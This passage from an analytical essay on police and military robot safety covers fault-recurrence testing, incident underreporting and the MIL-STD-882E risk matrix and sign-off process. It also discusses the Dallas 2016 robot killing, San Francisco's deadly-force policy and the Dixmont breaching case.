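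Showing a large improvement takes much longer. To support a claim that the robot now moves only once every 2,000 hours, one-tenth of the old rate, the team would need 6,000 hours without a movement, which is 250 days of running day and night.

Repeating the trigger is much faster. Suppose the arm moves in 18 of 20 runs on a vibrating table with the old connector, and with the new one it doesn't move in any of 60 runs. If the repair had no effect, 60 clean runs would be practically impossible. The team can get this result in a day or two.

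However, the vibration test covers only the connector. The three movements that Foster-Miller acknowledged in SWORDS had three different causes. If the loose connector caused only one of the prototype's two movements, the repair may have only halved the rate. The robot would still have about a 22% chance of running for 600 hours without a movement. The team therefore needs both the vibration test to check the repair and the ordinary running hours to look for other causes.

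### Missing reports and commercial secrecy

Testers can learn from an earlier accident only if they hear about it, and the gun's manufacturer did not tell South Africa about the earlier pin failure. Military buyers could require suppliers to report safety faults that any customer finds, and police forces should require the same in their robot contracts.

Public reports from 2026 of police or military robots accidentally injuring people are hard to find. The robots may have become safer, or the people who know about injuries may not have published them. Knightscope's 2016 record may also have left out injuries. The company said that its robots had run for more than 35,000 hours "without any reported incidents", but a parent whose child is bruised may go home without reporting it. The parents of a boy hurt by one of the robots said a guard had told them that it had hurt another child days earlier.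 Nobody seems to have confirmed that claim, which a public log might have settled.

Individual buyers may also see too few incidents to notice a pattern. Proof News counted at least 21 security robot deployments in the United States in the past decade, according to Here & Now's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026). Suppose 21 deployments each ran for 2,000 hours, and the robots shared a fault that appeared once every 10,000 hours. The fault would appear about four times across all the sites, but the chance of it appearing twice at any one site would be only about 2%, so managers there would probably treat the first case as a freak accident.

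The company that makes or runs a robot often holds the best evidence. When a Starship delivery robot struck a woman at Arizona State University, the ASU Police Department had its own footage. An officer noted that nothing seemed to be in front of the robot when it changed direction and hit her. Starship said it would need about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock to retrieve their footage, and asked the police for copies of their video. Without a separate camera, investigators would have had to wait for Starship's video.

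Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed report could reveal a design to competitors or show a suspect how to disable a police robot. A company that reports every bump may also look more dangerous than one that reports none, and lawyers may warn that plaintiffs will use any admission in a lawsuit.

These reasons don't justify hiding the whole incident. A public report could describe the injury, the type of fault, the conditions, the hours of use and the repair, while an independent investigator sees the code and the full video. Police should require every supplier to report on the same terms, including near misses, so that companies don't lose contracts for disclosing incidents their competitors would hide.

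### Blaming a new design for an old fault

Testers can also give an old accident too much weight. If Foster-Miller had repaired the wiring of SWORDS as it claimed, the earlier electrical faults alone were a poor reason to stop the robots from moving in Iraq. The restriction made them much less useful, and a company vice president asked National Defense why the Army didn't "just put it on a tripod" if the robot had to stay in one place. But the Army had not worked out tactics for armed ground robots, so commanders had a reason for caution even if the wiring was sound.

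An accident is also poor evidence of how a machine performs otherwise. The Defense Science Board called the Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles it engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board recommended keeping the Patriot in service while giving operators more control and fixing the identification system.

The drone boats' record has improved since 2025. In June 2026, a boat made by Saronic, one of the companies involved in the July collision, rescued a helicopter crew from the sea (Novelly, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*, 2026). A month later, the Navy drove a version of the other company's boat loaded with explosives into a decommissioned ship, and the boat worked as designed (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time*, 2026).

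Those successes are good reasons not to dismiss the boats over two accidents in trials, but they are weak evidence that the faults have been fixed, because neither mission is known to have involved a boat under tow or a stalled boat in another's path. A buyer should ask the maker to repeat those conditions with the current hardware and software. If the boat does not move under its own power while being towed and avoids the stalled boat, the old accidents should count for much less. If the maker refuses the test, the buyer should assume that the faults remain.

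## When is the remaining risk accepted, and who accepts it?

Even after engineers have recreated every past accident and fixed the faults they found, a robot might still hurt someone. An official then has to decide whether to expose people to that risk. The US military makes this decision under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). Engineers use the standard to grade each hazard, and the grade determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. The standard sets no general limit on how dangerous a machine may be.

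### How engineers grade a hazard

Engineers first assign the mishap that a hazard could cause to one of four severity categories. Injury, financial loss or environmental damage alone is enough to determine the category, though the table omits environmental damage.

| Severity | Injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
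| Marginal | Injury that costs someone at least one day of work | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

These categories suit a workforce better than the public. Suppose a robot dog knocks over a retired man, who spends two weeks in hospital and recovers fully. The injury is not critical, because only one person is in hospital. He also has no working days to lose, so an engineer who applied the definitions literally could call it negligible. A police force that borrowed the standard would need to rewrite the categories.

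Next, engineers estimate how probable the mishap is. The standard describes the levels in words, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item", and an appendix gives example numbers. The department generally prefers real data on how often something happens, but allows engineers to rely on the verbal descriptions if they have none. A matrix then combines severity and probability into a risk level:

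| Probability, with the example numbers | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

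A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Training people to avoid a hazard or giving them protective equipment does not count as eliminating it.

Suppose a robot dog's arm can swing without a command. Engineers estimate a 1 in 20 chance that this happens during the robot's life, a 1 in 10 chance that someone is within reach when it does, and a 1 in 10 chance that the blow kills them. The chance that the fault kills someone is therefore 1 in 2,000 (1/20 × 1/10 × 1/10). A death counts as catastrophic and a 1 in 2,000 chance counts as remote, so the risk is rated serious.

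### Reducing the risk first

Engineers should try to remove a hazard before they ask anyone to accept it. If they cannot, the standard lists the other measures from most to least effective. For the swinging arm, the list might look like this:

1. Buy a robot without an arm, which eliminates the hazard.
2. Fit a weaker motor, so that a blow does less damage.
3. Add a device that interrupts the accident, such as a brake that locks the arm when it moves without a command.
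4. Add a warning, such as a tone that sounds whenever the arm has power.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Programmes should avoid relying on the fifth group alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. The NYPD's advice to keep clear of a moving robot belongs to this weakest group.

Engineers must then check that each measure works. They record the result in a hazard tracking system, which lists every hazard with its original risk, its target risk, the measures they chose and each official's acceptance of the risk.

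MIL-STD-882E specifies who must sign for a serious risk, but *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) points out that it gives little detail on measures for particular levels of risk. For example, an engineer can't look up how reliable a robot arm's brake should be. The paper suggests borrowing from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars.

### Who signs, and when

Under the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the programme manager accepts low and medium risks. Serious risks go to an official at the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and high risks go to the acquisition executive, the most senior purchasing official in the armed service concerned.

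For serious and high risks, a user representative must also formally agree. When the military fields a robot, the representative comes from the command that represents its future users, and for a test, from the command responsible for the people at risk. The representative must be at the same level as the official accepting the risk, which makes it easier to refuse. But users may want the robot as much as the buyers do, and nobody in this arrangement represents bystanders, such as a neighbour behind a wall.

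The titles are changing. In November 2025, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced a reorganisation of the programme executive offices under "portfolio acquisition executives" (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The U.S. Air Force changed the title of all its programme executive officers on 4 July 2026, according to its *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). So a portfolio acquisition executive would presumably now accept the serious risk from the arm on an Air Force robot.

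Hegseth described each of these executives as a "single accountable official". This makes it clear whom to blame after an accident, but the official who accepts the risk also has to deliver equipment, and refusing to accept it could delay delivery.

Officials must accept a known risk before anyone, including people in tests, is exposed to it, so one robot may need several acceptances. *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association, covers separate scenarios for tests, fielding and the period after fielding. For example, one official might accept the risk to four trained engineers on a closed range, and another might later refuse to let 40 soldiers use the same machine.

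If accident reports later show that the arm swings more often than engineers estimated, an official must accept the revised risk. The government must also keep a record of the exact configuration and the supporting documents for as long as the system exists, so investigators can find out whether the official who signed knew about the fault.

Commanders make a separate decision about each activity. In the U.S. Army's *Commander's Risk Management and Risk Decision*, a garrison commander leaves "extremely high" risks to a more senior commander, keeps authority over high ones, and delegates some of the lower ones. After an acquisition official accepts that a robot's arm occasionally swings, a commander might still have to decide whether to use the robot in a crowded room. The commander can make that decision well only if someone passes on what the acquisition official knew.

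### Changes to the standard since 2023

The department issued an amendment, Change 1, on 27 September 2023. Its main purpose was to add civilian harm to the standard, according to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023). The new definition covers harm from military operations "during the conduct of hostilities", so it would not cover a farmer crushed by a supply robot during a peacetime exercise. However, engineers already had to consider effects on the public when they looked for hazards.

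A larger revision has been under discussion for years. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force would prepare a new version, 882F, if the group recommended it and a Pentagon council approved. A standards catalogue lists the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) as the most current version, and the Air Force's May 2026 rules for the AEDC test centre still refer to it.

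The meaning of a risk label can depend on the organisation using it. The department lets its branches adapt the matrix with formal approval, and AEDC has merged the medium and low levels into a single "low" level that a squadron commander or director can accept. The original matrix rates a fault that could kill as at least a medium risk, even when it is improbable, so "low risk" at AEDC can include a fault that could kill someone. A city council told that a robot is low risk would need to see the matrix to know whether the label covers such faults.

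### One robot, four answers

The grade also depends on the unit engineers use for the probability of a mishap. According to the standard's appendix, they can express it per machine, per mile, per flight hour or per year of service, among other options. They must write down their choice, but they have a great deal of freedom in making it.

Suppose the military buys 1,000 of the robots with the faulty arm. During its life, each robot goes on 1,000 deployments and meets 5,000 different people. The physical danger is the same in every row of this table:

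| What officials count | Chance of a death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One deployment | 1 in 2 million | Improbable, so medium. The programme manager can accept it |
| One robot over its life | 1 in 2,000 | Remote, so serious. It goes to the programme executive level |
| All 1,000 robots over their lives | 39% chance of at least one death | Frequent, so high. It goes to the acquisition executive |
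| One of the 5,000 people a robot meets | 1 in 10 million | The matrix has no place for this figure |

If each of the fleet's 1,000 robots has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a death, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1,999/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. On average, the fleet would cause 0.5 deaths (1,000 ÷ 2,000).

A programme manager could therefore keep the decision for themselves by counting deployments. All the figures are correct, but they measure different things. A soldier who will stand next to the robot wants to know the risk to one person. An official buying 1,000 robots should know there is a substantial chance that one of them will kill someone. The simplest safeguard is to put all four figures on the form the official signs and send the decision to the most senior person required by any of the figures.

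### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British law, employers must reduce risks to their workers and the public as far as is "reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a clutch that lets the arm slip costs £400 per robot and prevents nine out of ten of these deaths. Fitting it to all 1,000 robots would cost £400,000 and prevent an average of 0.45 deaths. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, an assumed figure, the clutch provides £900,000 of benefit, so they should buy it. At £1,500 per robot, the total of £1.5 million would exceed the benefit, but a British employer would probably still have to fit the clutch because the cost would not be grossly more than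 the benefit. No fixed ratio defines "grossly", so employers and lawyers can dispute where the limit lies.

The American standard is weaker on this point. Under it, programmes should reduce risk to the "lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". But it defines an acceptable risk as one that the responsible official is willing to accept without further measures, which is circular. In Britain, by contrast, a court can decide afterwards that the employer should have done more.

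The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, also uses numerical guidelines for an individual's risk of death. It generally treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable and does not usually press for more measures. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the employer has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable.

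A person who meets the robot once has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying, a tenth of the lowest of these figures. But this assumes that the 5,000 people share the risk equally. Suppose instead that half of the total risk falls on five officers who handle the robot for five years. Each officer's risk is then 1 in 20,000 over the five years (1/4,000 ÷ 5), or 1 in 100,000 a year. The guidelines treat this as tolerable for a worker, but only if the force has already taken every reasonably practicable measure. The force may therefore still have to fit a clutch to protect its officers, even when the robot's risk to a passer-by is broadly acceptable.

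Limits on individual risk also don't cap the total number of deaths, which can grow with the size of the fleet. If an army bought 100,000 of these robots, the risk to each passer-by would stay at 1 in 10 million, but the expected number of deaths would rise to 50. US missile test ranges limit both the risk to any one member of the public and the total expected casualties from a launch, and a police regulator could do the same. A hypothetical limit of 0.1 expected deaths over the life of a fleet would rule out the 1,000 robots, even though the risk to each passer-by would be small.

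### Software and autonomy

The probability of a software failure is much harder to estimate than that of a mechanical failure. In the standard, the department acknowledges that the probability of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on past data. Engineers therefore grade software by how much control it has and how severe a mishap could be, without estimating a probability at this stage.

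Software falls into five categories of control. "Autonomous" software can operate something dangerous, and no person or mechanism can safely intervene in time. "Semi-autonomous" software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. Software in the third category has several independent safeguards against each hazard. Software in the fourth only informs an operator's decisions, and software in the fifth has no effect on safety.

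"Autonomous" therefore means something different here than in most discussions of robots. An officer steers the NYPD's robot dog, but the software that balances it would probably still be in the most demanding category, because nobody can take over while the robot is falling.

If such a fall could kill or permanently disable someone, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If they leave any of this undone, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or asks for formal acceptance of a high risk.

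This rule is a sensible default for commercial robots. A buyer that can't get the source code from the manufacturer has to take the problem to a senior official instead of assuming the code is fine. A police force could adopt the rule without the Pentagon's bureaucracy.

If a separate monitor leaves time to stop the robot safely, the software moves to the semi-autonomous category, and engineers no longer have to analyse the code for faults that could cause critical injuries but not death. They must still analyse it for faults that could kill, until the robot has several independent safeguards.

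The method fits learned software less well. The code of a neural network trained to recognise people may be a short program that multiplies millions of numbers. Whether the network recognises a man under a blanket depends on those numbers, so an engineer could read every line of code and find nothing wrong. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), an Army safety office briefing, states that current safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI. The office had begun to update its software rules, including the criteria for control and severity.

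The Pentagon has also updated its safety guide for unmanned systems to cover AI, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*. The guide gives programme managers principles for design and operation, but they must still judge how much evidence about a neural network is enough.

### Where the matrix goes wrong

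The probability bands are broad. In the example numbers, "remote" runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. A fleet of 1,000 robots at the top of this band would be expected to kill about one person, and a fleet of the same size at the bottom would be expected to kill 0.001. Both risks are graded "serious", and the same official would accept them. An engineering team could make a robot hundreds of times safer without changing its grade, which leaves a manager with little reason to pay for the work.

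The matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one fault has a 1 in 900,000 chance of killing someone, and another has a 1 in 1,100 chance of causing someone to lose a hand. Both probabilities count as remote, so the first risk is rated serious because a death is catastrophic, and the second is rated medium because the loss of a hand is critical. But the second mishap is about 800 times as likely, so this ranking is right only if a death is more than about 800 times as bad as the loss of a hand. Some people may believe that, but the programme has not asked anyone whether they do.

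Engineers grade hazards one at a time, so how they divide the list affects who signs off on the risk. Suppose four separate faults in a robot each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone, and each is graded a serious risk. If engineers listed them together as "the robot kills someone", the chance would be about 1 in 500, which counts as occasional and makes the risk high. Listing faults separately and in careful detail could therefore keep the total risk from reaching the most senior official.

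The most basic problem is that the probabilities may be little better than guesses. By the rule of three, testers would have to run robots through about 6,000 complete service lives without a death to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no more than 1 in 2,000 per life. No programme can do that before fielding. Engineers instead multiply estimates, as in the example of the swinging arm, which also multiplies the errors. If all three estimates were too low by a factor of three, the true chance would be 27 in 2,000, or about 1 in 74. That would move the probability up two bands and change the risk from serious to high.

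Engineers under pressure can also adjust their estimates to reach the result a manager wants. If the manager wants to avoid sending a decision upwards, they can easily find a reason to assume that a person will be within reach one time in 100 rather than one time in 10. Giving a range would be more honest than giving a single figure. If the plausible chance runs from 1 in 70 to 1 in 50,000, the official should see both figures and treat the risk as high until tests rule out 1 in 70.

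### Accepting risk without a probability

The STPA method described earlier, which Army and Pentagon safety staff recommend for AI, avoids this guesswork. If the arm swings because its controller carries out an old command after a restart, analysts would write a rule that the arm must stay still until the operator presses a button. Testers would then cut the power to check that the arm follows the rule. The official would receive the rules with the test results.

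Anyone can check whether testers cut the power and whether the arm moved, but few people can judge a claimed probability of 1 in 2,000. Mutuel adds that the analysis can include doctrine, training and culture, which hardware failure rates leave out. Using her office's method on aircraft-launched drones revealed missing links between parts of the system and produced new test cases. The method's example list of people with something to lose also included noncombatants.

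The official still has to decide when the list is long enough. STPA does not give probabilities, so it cannot help the official decide whether to spend £400,000 on a clutch or on better brakes. If no maintenance technician takes part, the analysts may also never consider what happens when someone kneels beside the robot to change its battery. Mutuel concludes that STPA is not a complete solution and presents it as a supplement to the standard's usual steps, which still end with someone signing to accept the remaining risk.

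### Why the signature is worth keeping

The best defence of the risk matrix is that engineers must write down what could kill someone, and a named person must accept that risk before anyone is exposed to it. When the danger seems greater, someone further from the programme makes the decision. A rough grade can be enough for this purpose, so this defence depends little on the matrix's arithmetic.

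The Pentagon's working group took a similar view when it looked for a commercial replacement. It considered 31 standards and found only one, GEIA-STD-0010, worth a full evaluation. Hales reports that the group rejected that standard partly because it had no mandatory matrix and did not require approval before people were exposed to a hazard.

Without a signed form, it is often impossible to find out after an accident whether anyone knew about the hazard. But signing can become a formality. An official with 200 forms to sign may read none of them, and may have moved to another job before the accident. The better reform is to keep the signature and add to the form the fleet and individual figures, the total across all hazards, and the range of plausible probabilities.

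### Who would sign in a police force?

US federal agencies already have something similar for robots that count as high-impact AI, because M-25-21 requires an official to sign for the risk. City police forces do not seem to have an equivalent. The New York and Los Angeles rules described earlier, from the council's vote to the supervisor's decision to send the robot in, do not appear to require anyone to record how likely the robot is to injure someone and accept that risk in their own name.

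The supervisor at the scene is poorly placed to accept the risk from a robot's built-in faults. When a man is barricaded in his flat, there is no time to ask how often a fault makes the robot's arm swing. Somebody else should have accepted that risk months before, while the supervisor can judge conditions at the scene, such as whether the hallway is too crowded. The Army's division of risk acceptance between acquisition officials and commanders is a good model.

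The police chief is the obvious person to accept serious risks, since the chief answers for the officers and the operation. A unit commander could accept lower risks, and the mayor or city manager, who is less likely to have asked for the robot, could accept high ones. The head of the tactical team could act as the user representative. Few chiefs can assess a neural network, so they would need advice from an engineer who works for neither the manufacturer nor the unit that wants the robot.

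The record could fit on one page. For the invented robot, it might read: "I accept a 1 in 2,000 chance that this robot's arm will kill someone during its working life. Engineers estimated this figure and have not confirmed it by testing." A chief who hesitates to sign this statement might ask for the clutch, or ban people from standing within reach of the arm while it has power. The record should also give the software version and an expiry date. AEDC reviews its low risks every three years and whenever someone modifies the system, but a robot that receives new software every few months would need a new signature more often.

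## Whose safety counts: the officer's, the bystander's or the suspect's?

A police chief who signs off on a robot's remaining risk also decides who will bear it. Sending a robot into a room usually makes officers safer, but it can make a neighbour or the suspect less safe. In the best-known case, police used a robot to kill someone.

### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson opened fire on officers at a protest in Dallas, killing five and wounding seven. Police cornered him in a college building, where a negotiator spent hours trying to persuade him to surrender. In a briefing for the US Congress, *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, James (2016) reports that Johnson said he wanted to kill officers and that they would eventually find explosives.

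Police chief David Brown ordered his tactical team to find a way to stop Johnson without putting more officers in danger. The team put a pound (about 450 grams) of the explosive C-4 on a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it to a wall beside Johnson and detonated the charge, killing him.

Nobody seems to have tested this use of the robot, and a single success is very weak evidence that the plan was safe. Brown said his officers improvised it in 15 to 20 minutes, according to MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*. The training materials the department released were a seven-slide presentation from 2003 that didn't mention using the robot as a weapon. In an account quoted in Dallas Observer's *Dallas County Grand Jury Declines to Indict Police Officers*, Brown said that a long cord failed to detonate the explosive and a backup remote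 detonator worked. If both had failed, police would have left a pound of explosive close to a gunman.

One expert quoted by James saw no basic ethical difference between the robot and a police sniper's rifle. The comparison is fair as far as Johnson is concerned, since he had killed five people and was still exchanging fire with police. But snipers practise with their rifles, and an explosion, unlike a bullet, can bring down a wall on someone in the next room.

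In January 2018, a grand jury declined to charge the officers. The authorities withheld the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018), so outsiders could not judge whether the police could safely have waited longer.

### San Francisco, 2022

San Francisco's police had to write a policy for their robots under AB 481, the California law on military equipment. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed banning the use of robots as force against people. The police crossed out his sentence and wrote that they could use robots for deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was as good, according to Mission Local (2022). Peskin accepted the change after the department argued that deadly force might sometimes be the only option. A police spokesman said the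 department had no specific plan for how it would use a robot to apply deadly force.

The board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November. Amendments required officers to try or consider other options first, and let only three senior officials authorise deadly force by robot. An assistant chief gave the 2017 Las Vegas mass shooting as an example of when police might need such force, according to Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022).

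The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) called the robots a last resort and ruled out arming them with guns. They could instead carry an explosive charge to break into a building, or to incapacitate or disorient a dangerous person. The department classed such a charge as intermediate force, or as a higher level if it seriously injured or killed someone. An officer therefore could not know the level of force in advance unless someone had measured what the charge does to a person at different distances.

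A week later, after protests, the board voted unanimously to ban deadly force by robot for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Supervisor Dean Preston, an opponent, said the public had not had enough time to comment. According to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), some officials objected that nothing of substance had changed. They were right that there was no new evidence about the robots, but there had been little for the first decision either, and residents who might be hurt had good reason to demand a say.

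The final rule, in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023), is that robots "will not be used as a deadly force option". This rule is narrower than Peskin's sentence because it does not expressly stop a robot from pushing or pinning someone. The policy also lets police use explosive breaching tools against barricaded suspects, and the list of tools includes a robot attachment that fires water with a shotgun cartridge.

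### A breaching charge in Maine

Breaking into a building with explosives can be dangerous, as police in Dixmont, Maine, found in 2018. Michael Grendell, who was apparently having a mental health crisis, had barricaded himself in his house. He began shooting after police broke a window with a pole on an armoured vehicle, and fired occasional rounds for about four hours, according to Bangor Daily News (2018). Police sent in a robot with an explosive to knock down a wall so that they could see him, but the whole house collapsed with him inside.

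Grendell climbed out and picked up a rifle, and police shot him in the face and torso. He survived and sued, alleging that police had used too much explosive (Bangor Daily News, 2019). He later settled for $400,000, according to WGAN's *Maine man whose house was blown up during standoff settles suit*.

The police had not planned to kill anyone with the robot, so a ban on using robots as a "deadly force option" might not have stopped them. A safer rule would be based on the harm an explosive charge could foreseeably cause. Before police use a charge near people, testers could detonate the same type against similar walls with instrumented dummies behind them.

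### Is it enough for a robot to be safer than an officer?

Supporters of police robots can argue that a robot does not have to be perfectly safe. If officers would otherwise break down the door, a robot that injures fewer people than they would is an improvement, even if it sometimes hurts someone. Rejecting it because of those injuries would leave people in greater danger.

This argument is sound if police compare the robot with the best alternative and count each group separately. The table gives invented numbers of serious injuries in 1,000 similar sieges.

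| Method | Officers | Neighbours | Suspects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers break in | 20 | 2 | 50 | 72 |
| A robot breaks in | 2 | 6 | 40 | 48 |
| Police wait and negotiate by phone | 5 | 2 | 20 | 27 |

Sending the robot leads to a third fewer injured people than sending officers, but three times as many injured neighbours, perhaps because its approach makes suspects shoot through walls. Waiting is better than sending either. A department that compared only the total injuries for the robot and the officers would choose the robot, overlooking both the added harm to neighbours and the better option of waiting.

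Police cannot always wait, because a man who is killing hostages may kill more of them in the meantime. They therefore need separate comparisons for different kinds of incident, but they lack the data for most of these. To show with 95% confidence that the robot injures neighbours in no more than 2 of 1,000 sieges, they would need about 1,500 deployments without such an injury. The San Francisco Police Department's *AB 481 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports seven deployments of ground robots in 2025 and no injuries. Even if those seven incidents were typical, they would rule out, with the same confidence, only injury rates above about 35%.

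Until there is more data, a department can compare methods in exercises. The same role players could face officers, a robot and a negotiator on the phone in turn, while observers count simulated shots, people in the line of fire and contacts with the robot. The results would not predict real injury rates, but they might show which method puts the neighbour in the most danger.

### Does a robot have a right to self-defence?

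Police often justify force by saying that an officer was in danger. A robot cannot be killed, so a man who attacks one with a knife is only damaging property. If he threatens nobody, the operator on the floor below has no reason to hurt him. Grendell shot the robot carrying the explosive towards him, and the shot injured nobody.

Supporters of lethal robots reply that police also use force to protect other people. Johnson was a threat to every officer who might have to approach him, and a hostage would be in just as much danger whether the police sent a robot or a person. One expert quoted by James argued that if circumstances justify lethal force, they justify it "in essentially every form".

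The reply is right about hostages, but it is weaker when the only people in danger are officers who could move back. A robot often lets police watch the suspect from behind cover, which gives them more time to decide, and they should use that time before they use force. A useful rule would require the operator to identify the person in danger before using force and to record the reason, and it would never accept damage to the robot as a justification.

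Testers can check whether officers follow such a rule by running an exercise in which a role player smashes the robot but poses no threat to anyone. Observers could then count how many officers respond as though he had attacked a colleague.

### Should people who did not consent have stricter protection?

Officers choose a dangerous job and receive pay, training and protective equipment, while a neighbour behind a thin wall hasn't agreed to any risk. This is a good reason to set a lower limit on her risk than on theirs, as Britain's workplace regulator does for members of the public.

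The suspect's position is less clear. Someone who shoots at people gives others a right to defend themselves, and it may be fair for him to bear more of the danger he created. However, police may have the wrong man, or he may be too ill to understand what he is doing. Even a guilty man, against whom force may be justified, has done nothing to deserve an injury from a loose connector in the robot's arm, so his conduct doesn't justify a lower standard for accidents.

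In Dixmont, the police planned to put the charge inside the house if they could, to reduce the danger to their own staff. They had told neighbours to leave or take shelter. The plan gave officers and neighbours some protection but exposed Grendell to the full blast. According to the Bangor Daily News, the neighbour who called the police had wanted them to help Grendell.

The best objection to stricter limits is that they can lead to more deaths. Suppose a gunman is firing through a wall towards a neighbour, who has a 5% chance of dying if police wait. A robot could end the siege but would have a 1% chance of killing her. A rule that capped the robot's risk at 0.1% would stop police from using it and leave her in five times as much danger. She would probably choose the robot if police could ask her.

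Police can allow for this by limiting the neighbour's total risk from the incident as well as her risk from the robot. They could use the robot if it makes her safer overall and no practicable alternative would make her safer still. If the robot makes only the officers safer, the stricter limit should apply. Estimates of these risks would be rough guesses during a siege, so the department should work through typical cases beforehand and decide which ones justify the robot.

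Officers' consent also has limits. A junior officer may not feel free to refuse an order to stand beside a robot that has malfunctioned in training. The department still has to reduce that officer's risk and cannot treat a signed contract as consent to every avoidable fault.

### Will police use force more often if they can do it remotely?

A robot that makes each use of force safer could still increase total injuries if it leads police to use force more often. Suppose police use a type of force 100 times a year and injure someone 10% of the time, causing 10 injuries. A robot halves the injury rate to 5%, but because it is easier to use, police now use force 250 times a year. Injuries rise to 12.5 a year.

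Stanley (2022), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that if operators can use force remotely and without risk to themselves, they will inevitably overuse it. He adds that they may hit the wrong person, especially if the radio signal is poor or someone hacks the robot. Hillary Ronen, one of the San Francisco supervisors who voted against the policy, said that a robot creates a "false distance" that makes killing easier.

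Other experts expected police to use lethal robots sparingly because the situation in Dallas was so unusual, and the record so far supports them. The Pentagon gave US police 479 bomb-disposal robots between 2006 and 2014, according to James, yet Dallas remains the only well-documented case in which police killed someone with one. The Dixmont case came close to being a second, and it should count as a use of force even though Grendell lived.

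Remote machines can also make force unnecessary. *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026) reports that deputies in Sacramento County disarmed a suspect with a magnet on a drone. Doing this by hand would have brought an officer within reach of the weapon.

Lethal force is rare, but police use pepper spray and foam projectiles far more often. San Francisco officers used flashbang grenades 31 times in 2025 and projectile launchers 38 times, so robots carrying such weapons could hurt people on many more occasions. Oakland's police dropped a plan to put shotguns on robots and chose pepper spray instead, according to Fortune.

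The prediction of overuse is plausible but unproven, and a police department could test it. Before a trial of any robot that can apply force, the department should record how often officers use each type of force in similar incidents. If uses of force per 100 incidents rise during the trial, the department should stop the trial and find out why, even if the injury rate per use has fallen.

### What US law asks of the police

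The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable seizures, including the use of excessive force to stop someone. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that judges should ask whether a reasonable officer at the scene would have used the same force. They consider how serious the crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the court ruled that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. They should warn him first if they can.

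These tests apply whether the officer fires a gun or presses a button on a robot's controls. They are for judging a particular decision after the event, so a buyer cannot use them to decide what malfunction rate to accept in a robot's arm. An accidental blow may not count as a seizure, because a seizure generally has to be intentional.

People who sue also have to overcome qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they act incompetently or disregard clearly established law, according to Justia's *Conlogue v. Hamilton* (2018). In one shooting case, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire granted officers immunity from a Fourth Amendment claim, even assuming they had used excessive force, because earlier law had not clearly prohibited their conduct. Courts have decided very few cases about force by robot, so the first people injured by robots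 may find it especially hard to win.

Bystanders may have even less protection. In 2017, a Maine trooper firing at a suspect killed Ambroshia Fagre, an 18-year-old in the same car. Bangor Daily News (2021) reported that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit because no reasonable jury could find that the trooper knew or should have known she was there. A robot's operator might make the same defence if the camera's narrow view missed a child behind a sofa. Police should therefore test whether operators can reliably find everyone in a furnished room, and prohibit force if they cannot.

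### What the law of armed conflict asks of soldiers

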